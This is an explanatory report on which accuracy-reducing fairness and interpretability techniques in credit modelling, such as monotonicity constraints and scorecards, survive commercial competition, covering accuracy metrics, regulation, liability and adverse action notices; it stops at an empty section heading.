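# Which accuracy-costly machine learning techniques survived commercial competition, and why

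## What does it mean for a technique to cost accuracy and still survive?

Some machine learning techniques reduce a model's accuracy or a product's earnings in exchange for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. A lender can use a monotonicity constraint to stop its credit model from treating a higher income as a sign of higher risk. A phone maker can add random noise to the statistics it collects so that nobody can learn much about any one user, an idea that differential privacy defines mathematically. A bank can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap between groups of applicants.

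Competition has eliminated only some of the techniques that reduce accuracy, even though companies that use them compete with companies that may not. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, reports that US lenders have run programmes against discrimination in their credit models for decades. Other techniques disappeared within a few years of launch, or never left the research literature. To explain the difference, we need a way to measure accuracy and a definition of survival that excludes techniques adopted only on paper.

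### Measuring accuracy

Most credit models produce a score, and the lender approves everybody above some cut-off. AUC measures how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Positive" can mean default in a model of risk or repayment in a model of creditworthiness.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example with ten applicants, five who repay and five who default, which makes 25 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. Model A scores the repayer higher in 20 of them, for an AUC of 0.80. Model B does so in 18, for an AUC of 0.72.

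The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS, describes only the best single cut-off. It is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of repayers above the cut-off and the share of defaulters above it. If the lender approves Model A's top five, it accepts four of the five repayers and one of the five defaulters, so the difference is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. No other cut-off gives a larger difference, so Model A's KS is 0.6. According to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), analysts often sort accounts into ten equal groups and calculate KS from the resulting table, and they usually regard anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as acceptable.

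| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from highest score to lowest (R repays, D defaults) | R D R R R D R D D D | R R R D D D R D R D |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| KS | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Outcome if the lender approves the top three | 2 repay, 1 defaults | 3 repay |

The models tie on KS and A has the higher AUC, but a lender that can fund only three loans should pick B, because A's advantage lies near the bottom of the list, where this lender approves nobody. A constraint may therefore lower AUC without losing a particular lender any money, or leave AUC unchanged and lose it a good deal.

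The Brier score measures whether the probabilities themselves are right. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives one borrower a 10% chance of default and another a 40% chance, and only the second defaults. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.185. Halving the forecasts to 5% and 20% keeps the borrowers in the same order, so AUC and KS don't change, but the Brier score worsens to about 0.32. This may not matter to a lender that only approves or rejects applicants, but one that sets interest rates from the halved forecasts would charge too little.

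Whichever measure a company uses, it has to compare its model with the best one it could have built without the technique. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, made that comparison on five public credit datasets, fitting models with and without monotonicity constraints to the same data and searching the same range of settings for both. The constraints reduced AUC by roughly zero to 2.9% in relative terms. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 2.9% loss is about 0.023.

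### Four kinds of cost

Lost accuracy matters to a company mainly because it can lose the company money, but the two are only loosely related. Black and colleagues found that some fair-lending teams compared alternative models by AUC, while others used KS, plain accuracy, or a forecast of dollars lost. Revenue can also fall while accuracy holds steady. A shop that lets customers switch off personal recommendations may sell less even though its recommendation model is as good as before. The accuracy cost of a technique is therefore the loss in predictive performance, or in the revenue that depends on it, compared with the best available model without the technique.

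Computing costs are separate from any loss of accuracy. A few of the lenders in the interviews build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1 or 2% of the best performance. The chosen model may be as accurate as the original, but the company has still paid to train all the others. One engineer described setting a fixed budget for the search for this reason.

The fourth drawback is delay, which companies can cause themselves. Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models because they fear being accused of using it to make decisions. Sometimes the builders aren't allowed to see the results of the fairness tests either. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, so they went back and forth with the other team. AUC doesn't measure this delay, but it could let a competitor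 launch three months earlier.

### Survival and diluted survival

A technique survives if companies keep using it in a competitive commercial product, at a setting strict enough to change what the model does. The second condition is needed because most of these techniques are adjustable. A company using differential privacy chooses how much noise to add, and a lender looking for a fairer model chooses how much performance to give up. In what this report calls diluted survival, a company keeps the technique in name but applies it so weakly that it reduces accuracy very little and provides very little protection.

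One engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search for less discriminatory models to show the regulator, which is very different from wanting to find one. A former regulator described several companies that would accept no drop in a model's performance. A search under that condition can only turn up less discriminatory models that perform at least as well as the original.

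A small loss of accuracy does not by itself show that a technique has been diluted, though. That depends on whether its protection still constrains the model. In Koklev's tests, the monotonicity constraints reduced AUC least on the large datasets, typically by under 0.2%, and they still ruled out any model in which a better credit record counts against the borrower.

### Five reasons to keep a costly technique

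A technique that reduces accuracy may survive because a rule requires it and a regulator checks. US financial regulators have long had the power to inspect firms routinely for lending discrimination, whether or not anyone has complained. The people Black and colleagues interviewed were emphatic that these inspections drove their work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that the team documented its searches for fairer models mostly to avoid an unpleasant examination. The sample included nobody from small lenders or state regulators, so this evidence is about the larger institutions.

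Liability, the risk of paying damages, settlements or penalties after a lawsuit or enforcement action, relies on the same fear but is less reliable. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists the factors that decide between liability and regulation. Liability is favoured when private parties know more about a risk than the authorities do, and regulation when those parties may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued for it. Administrative costs also matter. In the model in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better.

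Customers may want the technique enough to pay for it, or to leave a company that doesn't use it. They can act on that preference only if they can tell whether they are getting the technique. A bank that buys software can write a test into the contract, but a person turned down for a loan has rarely seen the model used in the decision.

A company that controls an operating system, a browser or an app store can impose the technique on every business that depends on it. Those businesses may then bear much of the lost revenue, and the company that made the decision little of it. This is quite different from a firm choosing to bear the cost itself.

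Finally, better methods, more data or cheaper computing may have reduced the loss of accuracy to almost nothing. Even a weak reason is then enough to keep the technique, and it can be hard to tell which of several weak reasons explains its survival.

### A lender's arithmetic

A hypothetical lender makes 60,000 loans a year, and 5.0% of them default. Constraining its model would raise the default rate to 5.1%, increasing defaults from 3,000 to 3,060. At a loss of $8,000 each, the extra 60 defaults would cost the lender $480,000 a year.

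The lender has to weigh this yearly cost of $480,000 against a possible penalty of $30 million if the unconstrained model turns out to break the law. The cost is 1.6% of the penalty, so the constraint saves money on average if it lowers the yearly chance of the penalty by more than 1.6 percentage points. Cutting that chance from 3% to 1% saves an average of $600,000 a year, so the lender should accept the constraint. Cutting it from 2% to 1% saves only $300,000, so a lender thinking only of money should refuse it.

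Inspection can make the constraint profitable by raising the odds that a violation is caught. Suppose the unconstrained model has a 20% chance of breaking the law in a given year, and the constraint would eliminate that chance. If examiners find one violation in four, the yearly risk of the penalty is 5%, well above the break-even point. If the law and penalty are the same but the lender faces only private lawsuits, which expose one violation in twenty, the risk is 1% and the constraint loses money. A lender that could pay only $10 million before going bankrupt has even less reason to adopt the constraint, because its break-even point rises to 4.8 percentage points. This is Shavell's argument about parties who cannot pay in full.

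A rival of the same size might not be exposed to the penalty, perhaps because the law does not cover its kind of business. Without some other reason to keep the constraint, it would drop it and save the $480,000, or $8 a loan, which it could take as profit or use to undercut the first lender. Attracting more customers could be such a reason, but if the rival earns $400 on each loan, the constraint would have to bring in 1,200 more customers, a 2% increase, to break even. Two companies with the same model and data can therefore reasonably make different decisions about the constraint.

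Real lenders seem to reason in a similar, if less tidy, way. Several people told Black and colleagues that the business side weighs the cost of the fairer model against the cost of a possible violation, and that an executive may reject the model and accept the legal risk.

### What happens when the pressure goes

Companies rarely explain why they keep a technique, and their explanations may be for show. The best available test is what they do after a pressure to use it disappears. If inspections stop and companies drop the technique within a year or two while nothing else has changed, inspections were probably why they kept it. If they continue to use it, the reason is much less clear.

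*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) shows why, using a hiring rule rather than a model. A presidential order required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make good-faith efforts to employ minority workers in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Because firms often gain and lose such contracts, Miller could use records from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as the rule started and stopped applying to them. The black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the rule first applied, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after it lapsed.

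The effect does not seem to have lasted because these employers expected the rule to return. Miller found that former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and that the effect lasted equally well whether or not they won another. Miller suggests that the rule had pushed employers to make lasting investments in how they screened applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools, and that these remained useful. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and Miller could not exclude other mechanisms, such as employers changing their beliefs about workers. Still, it seems right that a rule can be the reason a practice exists even if the practice no longer depends on it.

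The test also works only if the pressure was having an effect before it was lifted. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, applied a design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that the same order had no effect on hiring or on the employment share of any minority group.

American lending is now undergoing a test of this kind. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate impact from its main credit discrimination regulation. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the change took effect on July 21, but that courts may not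 accept the bureau's reading of the law. The bureau had already closed the parts of its open examinations that relied on the doctrine, according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*.

The rule change is a messy experiment, partly because lenders have reason to expect the old regime back. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that many would keep their compliance programmes, because claims stay open for five years and a future administration could revive the reviews. On October 29, two organisations sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Other pressures on lenders have also changed. California's legislature passed a bill to increase the state's own enforcement, according to Place (2026) in *As feds retreat, California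 boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

Techniques may also survive out of habit. One engineer, interviewed before the new rule, told Black and colleagues that the fair-lending staff at the engineer's company defended old methods as good enough and resisted changing them. Such staff may carry on for years without anyone deciding they should. Outsiders would struggle to tell if they stopped, because supervision is confidential and lenders publish little about their tests. If a lender still gives up some profit for a fairer model in 2027, that will be better evidence that the technique survived than the mere existence of a fair-lending team.

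### Counting the failures

Even a good test misleads if applied only to techniques that survived, because judging whether a factor helped also requires knowing how many techniques failed with and without it. Suppose companies tried fifty techniques, forty of which had a regulator behind them, and ten survived, including eight of the forty. The survival rate was 20% both with regulation (eight of forty) and without it (two of ten), so regulation made no difference. Someone who looked only at the survivors could wrongly credit regulation, because eight of the ten had a regulator behind them.

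Such a list also understates how much accuracy these techniques lose, because the ones that lose the most are more likely to be missing from it. The missing ones are hard to find because, although a public launch and withdrawal leaves a record, companies usually don't disclose techniques they tried internally and dropped after disappointing results.

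## How much accuracy do monotonic and sparse credit models give up?

Monotonicity constraints appear to reduce accuracy very little for large consumer lenders, sometimes too little to measure. Results are less consistent for models small enough for a person to read, which match the most complex models available in some tests and fall several percent short in others. The results depend largely on the data and on which models the researchers chose to compare.

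### From scorecards to boosted trees

A scorecard is a table that awards points for each fact about an applicant. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example row for length of credit history, in which less than one year earns −100 points, one to two years 0, two to four years 20, four to eight years 40, and eight or more 100. Suppose a second row awards 60 points to applicants whose debt payments take less than 20% of their income, 30 points for 20 to 35%, and −40 above that. Someone with three years of credit history whose debt payments take 40% of their income scores 20 minus 40, or −20, which the lender compares with its cut-off.

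The points come from past loans. If a range of values contains 30% of the loans that turned out well and 10% of those that turned out badly, its "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. A range with equal shares of both gets zero. Modellers use these weights to decide which inputs to give a row in the scorecard, and they adjust the ranges by hand until risk only rises or only falls along each row. They then often set the final points with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The finished scorecard is therefore monotonic and usually sparse.

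Gradient-boosted trees, now a standard tool in credit modelling, are much harder to read. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt payments exceed 35% of income, and assigns the same value to everyone in the same final group, or leaf. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their values. Because one question can follow another, a tree can treat a high debt-to-income ratio as more dangerous for someone who has just missed a payment, which a scorecard that only adds up points for separate facts can't do.

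Nobody can read a thousand trees, though, and some of them will have fitted chance patterns in the data. The combined model may then predict that a borrower becomes riskier as income rises above some level. This causes trouble when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Sembolini and colleagues, 2021), a study from the credit bureau Equifax, found that unconstrained models produced nonsensical explanations in all four cases it examined.

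### What the constraint does inside a tree

A monotonicity constraint removes these reversals without giving up the trees. The documentation page XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, from one of the main boosting libraries, defines an increasing constraint on an input x as

f(x, other inputs) ≤ f(x′, other inputs) whenever x ≤ x′.

If two applicants differ only in their debt-to-income ratio, the model must predict at least as high a risk for the one with the higher ratio. This rule doesn't apply to applicants who also differ in other ways.

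A tree that predicts default rates might divide borrowers at a debt-to-income ratio of 35%. Those below the line default 4% of the time and those above it 10%, so the split obeys the constraint that predicted risk can't fall as the ratio rises. The algorithm next considers dividing the upper group at 50%. Borrowers between 35% and 50% default 11% of the time, but those above 50% only 7%, perhaps because the lender approved very indebted people only when they had some other strength. The constraint forbids this split, so the algorithm has to look for another.

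Later splits on other inputs could bring the reversal back, so forbidding splits is not enough. Suppose the algorithm divides the group with lower debt-to-income ratios by whether the borrower has missed a payment, and borrowers who have missed one default 9% of the time. It then divides the group with higher ratios by income, and high earners there default 8% of the time. A high earner with a missed payment would have a predicted risk of 9% at a debt-to-income ratio of 34%, and 8% at 36%.

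The usual remedy is to limit the leaf values. In 2020, the LightGBM library used the midpoint between the two original groups' values, here 7%, as the maximum for leaves on the lower side and the minimum for leaves on the upper side. The leaf for borrowers with a low ratio and a missed payment therefore gets 7% instead of 9%. This removes the reversal but understates these borrowers' risk by two percentage points.

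Part of this error comes from the midpoint, not from monotonicity. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposes comparing each leaf only with the values it might contradict. In the example, the 9% could stay, and the algorithm would later raise the high earners' leaf from 8% to 9%, an error of one point. On census data, the paper's best method reduced prediction error by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the model's best point, compared with the midpoint method. The improvement is small, but it shows that better software can recover some of the accuracy lost to a constraint without loosening it.

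Each tree in the finished model obeys the constraint, and so does their sum.

### What the constraint costs

Koklev ran the paired comparison described earlier with three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on each of the five datasets, which makes fifteen comparisons. Each search covered 625 combinations of settings (256 for the largest dataset), and both models in a pair faced the same held-back records. The "price of monotonicity" is the share of AUC that the constraint removes:

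price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints × 100%

A fall from 0.800 to 0.792 is a 1% performance loss. Lower Brier scores are better, so the formula reverses the subtraction for them, and a positive loss always means that the constraint made the model worse.

To check whether a difference in accuracy between two models might be luck, Koklev redrew each test set 1,000 times, picking records at random with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval around the estimate. Koklev tested both models on the same redrawn records, so an unusually easy or hard draw affects both alike and largely cancels out.

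| Dataset | Training records | Inputs constrained | Average AUC loss | Average worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (US peer-to-peer loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
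| German Credit (consumer loans) | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If a model has an AUC of 0.80, a 0.1% loss means it ranks about 8 more pairs in every 10,000 the wrong way round, and a 2.4% loss means about 190 more. The interval excluded zero in ten of the fifteen comparisons, but in none of those on German Credit, where the test set had only 300 applicants. The constrained CatBoost model did 0.5% better there than the unconstrained one, but this could easily be chance.

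The Polish result is worse than its AUC suggests. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and the constrained models lost 14 to 16% on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that focuses on such rare cases. Together with the 12.9% rise in the Brier score, this means the constraints damaged the predicted probabilities much more than the overall ranking, which would be a real problem for a bank that used those probabilities to set interest rates.

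A constraint should reduce accuracy less when there are more data. With 829,000 loans, there are enough borrowers at every credit score for an unconstrained model to learn that risk falls as the score rises, so adding the constraint changes little. The Polish models had to satisfy 41 constraints with only about 350 bankruptcies to learn from. Some of those constraints may also have been wrong for some companies. For instance, Koklev required risk to fall as the ratio of sales to inventory rose, but a company can have a high ratio because it can no longer afford stock.

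Neither the amount of data nor the share of constrained inputs explains the pattern alone. Give Me Some Credit had constraints on 60% of its inputs, almost the same share as the Polish data, and lost 0.2%. German Credit, by far the smallest dataset, had constraints on a fifth of its inputs and lost 0.3%. Koklev suggests that the number of constraints relative to the number of records may matter. These results don't support that idea, because the German and Polish data had almost the same ratio (one constraint per 175 and 179 training records, respectively) but very different measured losses. However, the German test set is too small to rule the idea out.

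The choice of constraints probably matters too. In the Taiwan data, Koklev required risk to rise with the amount of credit granted, although banks tend to give larger limits to customers they consider safe. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) used the same data but constrained only the six inputs that record late payments. Its model adds up one curve for each input, learned by a small neural network. The AUC was 0.792 with the constraints and 0.789 without them. The gain could be luck, and the type of model was different from Koklev's, but the constraints did no visible harm. Some of the 1.1% loss that Koklev measured may therefore come from a few doubtful constraints.

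Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could only increase the predicted risk. With XGBoost, the average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. It reached 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit and 9.7% on Lending Club, the two datasets where the correct constraints had barely reduced AUC. The constraints were evidently strict enough to change the model, which is required to count as full rather than diluted survival. The correct ones lost little accuracy because they agreed with the data. On the Polish data the loss grew only 1.6-fold, which also suggests that some of the original signs there were poor.

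Wang and colleagues warn that lenders who record missing information as zero can accidentally reverse an input's apparent relationship with risk. One input in the study was missing 84.7% of the time.

Constraints can also make a model more accurate. Wang and colleagues worked at Intuit, which makes small-business loans averaging $19,000. They had hundreds of inputs from noisy bank records and tens of thousands of loans, of which little more than a quarter had reached maturity. Constraints raised KS by an average of 8% and AUC by about 3%, although Koklev's reasoning suggests that they should reduce accuracy in a setting like this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the constraints stopped the model from fitting noise. However, they do not report searching for the best settings for the unconstrained model, so better tuning might have achieved part of the same gain.

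### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large changes in individual borrowers' predicted risk. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints and compared the predictions for each borrower. The constraints pulled high and low estimates towards the average.

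Under the constrained model, predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which explains why the model was less accurate. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, who co-wrote the study, explains that some borrowers whose predicted risk rose had been considered safe by the original model, and that these were often younger people with higher incomes. The constrained model was worse at identifying both very risky and very safe borrowers.

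Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. This seems plausible for a lender that only approves or rejects. If the cut-off is a 20% risk of default, a borrower whose predicted risk rises from 4% to 6% still gets the loan, and one whose predicted risk falls from 22% to 18% now gets it too. But a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would charge the safer borrower more and the riskier one less. The safer borrower might then find a better offer from a rival with an unconstrained model, while the riskier one would have good reason to stay. The study did not test this, but it is one way a small loss of accuracy could cost a lender a lot of money under competition.

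The size of the loss is uncertain even for this one lender. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso put the loss "in the second decimal". If they mean AUC, a drop of 0.01 from 0.70 would be a loss of 1.4%, more than ten times what Koklev found on Lending Club loans. Koklev constrained only three of eight inputs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but the lower figure may not apply to another lender's model.

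### Can a readable model be as accurate?

A monotonic model made of a thousand trees is more predictable than an unconstrained one, but it is no easier to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that important decisions usually don't require models that are this hard to read. Rudin writes that complex and simple models differ little in accuracy when the data are a carefully prepared table of meaningful inputs.

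Rudin's example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting them. The most accurate models in the end were sparse. If this is typical, tests on fixed public datasets understate the value of a readable model, because nobody goes back to fix the data.

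Companies may still prefer the complex model, even when a sparse one is just as accurate, because the sparse one can bring in less revenue. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, requires more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, three simple rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate, but no vendor has an obvious way to charge for them. Rudin sees policy as the only solution and has proposed forbidding black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless the user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, predicts that such a rule would make black boxes rare in these decisions.

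Credit scoring provided a public test of the argument in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, supplied the data for the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The organisers wanted entrants to build a complicated black box and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted a model that people could understand directly, as We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* recounts. The model sorted the 23 inputs into groups, gave each group its own small risk score, and combined those scores into a final one. The team observes in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. FICO gave the entry a recognition award.

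FICO's data suited the argument unusually well because someone had already turned the raw records into 23 inputs that meant something to a lender before the contest began. The result is good evidence that a readable model can make full use of well-prepared inputs, but weaker evidence about a lender that starts from millions of bank transactions.

Intuit was such a lender, and its comparison gives each side something. Wang and colleagues trained several models on 75% of their data and measured KS on the rest:

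| Model | KS |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.335 |
| Neural network | 0.385 |
| Random forest (an average of many separate trees) | 0.390 |
| Boosted trees from another library | 0.408 |
| Scorecard | 0.410 |
| XGBoost | 0.437 |

XGBoost with monotonicity constraints beat the scorecard by 7%, and Intuit has used it to assess loan applications since July 2019. Wang and colleagues expected it to cut default rates by 20%, but they made that forecast before most of the loans had matured. The scorecard beat every other model in the table. The constraints raised KS by about 8% in a separate test, so an unconstrained XGBoost model might only have tied with the scorecard. The constraints therefore seem to be part of why the complex model was worth having for Intuit.

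The table also shows that a weak baseline can exaggerate how much accuracy simple models give up. XGBoost improved KS by 0.102 over plain logistic regression. The scorecard achieved almost three quarters of that gain (0.075), probably because dividing inputs into ranges lets it fit curves that plain logistic regression misses. Chen and Ye report that logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.736 on the Taiwan data, against 0.789 for a conventional neural network, and 0.779 against 0.800 on Give Me Some Credit. They did not test a scorecard, but their monotonic additive model, whose curves a person can inspect one at a time, matched the neural network on both datasets.

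Similar caution applies to *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021), a Bank of Spain study that used private data from a major Spanish bank. It found that machine learning models outperformed traditional ones such as logistic regression. The improvement in classification was as much as 20%, according to Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models*, but complexity helped only up to a point. The advantage of complex models is therefore not limited to public datasets, but the study doesn't settle how much of it a well-made scorecard or additive model could recover.

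### What public data leave out

A lender can't assume it would lose as much accuracy as Koklev's models did. Koklev calls it an open question whether the results apply to the private data and carefully built inputs that lenders use. Four of the five tests also divided the records at random, so the models were tested on loans much like those they had trained on. A lender's model always has to predict later loans, sometimes in a different economy. Only the Lending Club test used later loans, with models trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018.

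Refused applicants are a harder problem. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, and heavily indebted borrowers who got a loan probably had something else in their favour. Very high debt can then look fairly safe in the data, as in the earlier example of the forbidden split. Modellers can try to fill this gap with reject inference, which *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) describes as adding data from rejected applications to the model. But nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid, so the added outcomes are guesses.

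Data on late payments can mislead in the same way. In the Taiwan data, Chen and Ye found that the default rate rose as the latest payment delay went from zero to three months, but fell at four. They doubt that a fourth month of delay makes anyone safer. They suggest that debt collectors may have pressed the worst payers harder, or that lenders may have turned away most people with such records.

Such distortions also affect the measured loss of accuracy, because the test records contain them too. A constrained model that correctly treats a four-month delay as worse than a three-month one will look less accurate on those records, even if it would do better on the next group of applicants. To find out whether it would, a lender would have to approve some people it would normally refuse and wait to see who repaid.

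## What keeps lenders using constrained credit models?

Lenders keep using constrained credit models partly because of the law. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse an applicant, and a monotonic model makes those reasons easier to produce and defend, though no US statute requires one. For large consumer lenders, the constraints also make a model easier to check and reduce its accuracy very little, so fairly weak legal pressure may be enough to keep lenders using them.

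### Who uses which model

By 2021, US lenders commonly used machine learning to find useful inputs for an ordinary logistic regression. Using a machine learning model to make the credit decision itself was still at an early stage, according to FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a market study based on interviews with lenders, vendors, regulators and consumer advocates. Adoption was furthest along in credit cards and unsecured personal loans. The biggest banks were building their own models, while mid-size and smaller banks were generally still deciding whether the improvement would justify the expense. Nonbank lenders used machine learning more widely than banks.

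Surveys from the period give higher figures, but for looser measures. In one that FinRegLab cites, 45% of consumer lending executives reported using AI in originations, a category that included streamlining the data fields on an application. In another, 88% of lenders planned to invest more in AI for credit risk, but that doesn't show which models they used. All of these figures are at least five years old, and the mix of models has probably changed since.

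Constraints seem to have helped lenders adopt machine learning more than they hindered it. Some lenders told FinRegLab that XGBoost models with monotonicity constraints, and with each input grouped into ranges as in a scorecard, performed up to 15 to 20% better than traditional regression and were still transparent enough. They didn't specify the measure, and Intuit's results suggest that the gain over a well-made scorecard would be smaller. Still, a lender that moved from regression to constrained trees could expect better accuracy, even if an unconstrained model would have been slightly more accurate. Other lenders preferred neural networks, also with a restricted structure, such as a single layer.

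### The duty to give reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give applicants they turn down an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The same requirement applies to some less favourable terms based on a credit report. Congress wanted to prevent discrimination and help people correct errors. For example, an applicant whose notice mentions a bankruptcy that never happened can challenge it.

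With a scorecard, the lender can read the reasons off the table. In the earlier example, the applicant had three years of credit history, worth 20 of a possible 100 points, and debt payments of 40% of income, worth −40 of a possible 60. The applicant fell 80 points short of the maximum for credit history and 100 short for debt payments, so the notice would list debt payments first and length of credit history second.

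A non-monotonic model can produce a reason for refusal that misleads the applicant, even when the lender calculates it correctly. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. The table shows one hypothetical applicant's predicted risk at different levels of card use, with everything else held fixed.

| Share of card limit in use | Risk in unconstrained model | Risk in monotonic model |
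|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 13% | 11.3% |
| 40% | 12% | 11.3% |
| 60% | 9% | 11.3% |

The applicant is using 40% of their card limit, and the lender refuses the loan because the unconstrained model predicts a risk of 12%. At 5% use, the predicted risk would have been 8%. Changing any other input would have lowered it less, so the notice gives "share of card limit in use" as the main reason for refusal. The applicant pays the balance down to 20% of the limit and applies again, but the predicted risk is now 13% and the lender refuses again for the same reason. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had instead borrowed more on the card and reached 60% of the limit.

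Both notices were accurate because card use counted against the applicant each time. But telling the applicant that the balance was "too high" would not have been useful, since a higher balance would have led to approval under the model.

The monotonic model's predicted risk can't fall as card use rises. If there are equal numbers of borrowers at each level, the model replaces the three upper predictions with their average, 11.3%. Paying down to 20% still doesn't get the applicant a loan, but it can no longer raise their predicted risk, and paying down to 5% does get them the loan. But the lender now refuses people using 60% of their limit, whom the unconstrained model would have approved. If the 9% estimate was right, the lender has lost some good customers.

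The constraint doesn't make every reason useful. For example, an applicant can't lengthen a short credit history through effort. The law doesn't require useful reasons either. FinRegLab notes that lenders have a lot of freedom in choosing which factors to list and whether to explain how they affected the decision. It treats as an open question whether notices should have to help people succeed next time. A lender could therefore argue that both notices in the example were lawful.

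Lenders told FinRegLab that uncertainty about the rules for adverse action notices shaped their use of machine learning and sometimes discouraged it. In a 2019 survey, executives said the biggest difficulty in using machine learning for credit decisions was explaining a model's results, particularly adverse actions. Doubt about what the law requires may therefore matter more than the law's text. A lender gives up little by using a monotonic model, and it becomes less likely to have to defend a strange reason as a valid one, which few compliance departments would want to do.

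### Complex models with explanations added later

Some lenders use a model that nobody can read, then calculate the reasons for each decision. A popular method uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players are the model's inputs, and the result is the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and a typical applicant's.

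Suppose a typical applicant has a risk of 4%. A recent missed payment alone would raise it to 6%, high debt alone to 7%, and both together to 15%. If we add the missed payment first, it accounts for 2 percentage points and debt for the other 9. If we add debt first, it accounts for 3 and the missed payment for 8. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives 6 points to debt and 5 to the missed payment, so the lender lists debt first.

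This is a reasonable way to rank the reasons, and it probably satisfies a rule that requires only the principal ones. But it doesn't show that more than half of the extra risk comes from the combination of the two problems, which would add only 5 points in total if each acted alone. It also doesn't correct a model that behaves oddly. In the card example, it would accurately show that card use raised the applicant's risk, and the applicant would still be misled. This is consistent with Equifax's finding that unconstrained models gave nonsensical explanations in all four of its cases. Constraints and after-the-fact explanations are better seen as complementary, because a model made of a thousand monotonic trees still needs some method of ranking its reasons.

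Several lenders nonetheless use models with far more inputs than a scorecard. FinRegLab describes a car-loan company that went from 23 inputs to more than 2,000. Upstart, an online lender, went from 23 in 2014 to more than 1,000 by the end of 2020. These companies owe applicants the same notices as everyone else, so the duty to give reasons can't explain why other lenders' models are small. It might still explain why they are monotonic, since a model can have 2,000 inputs and obey a constraint on every one.

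Banks and other lenders face the same notice rules but different supervision, which makes them a useful comparison. FinRegLab found that nonbanks used more machine learning and lists several likely causes, including the absence of bank-like rules on model risk and less consistent examination. This suggests that supervision makes banks more cautious. But nonbanks also had newer computer systems, digital businesses and private equity investors attracted to new technology, which could also explain the difference.

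### What bank examiners asked for

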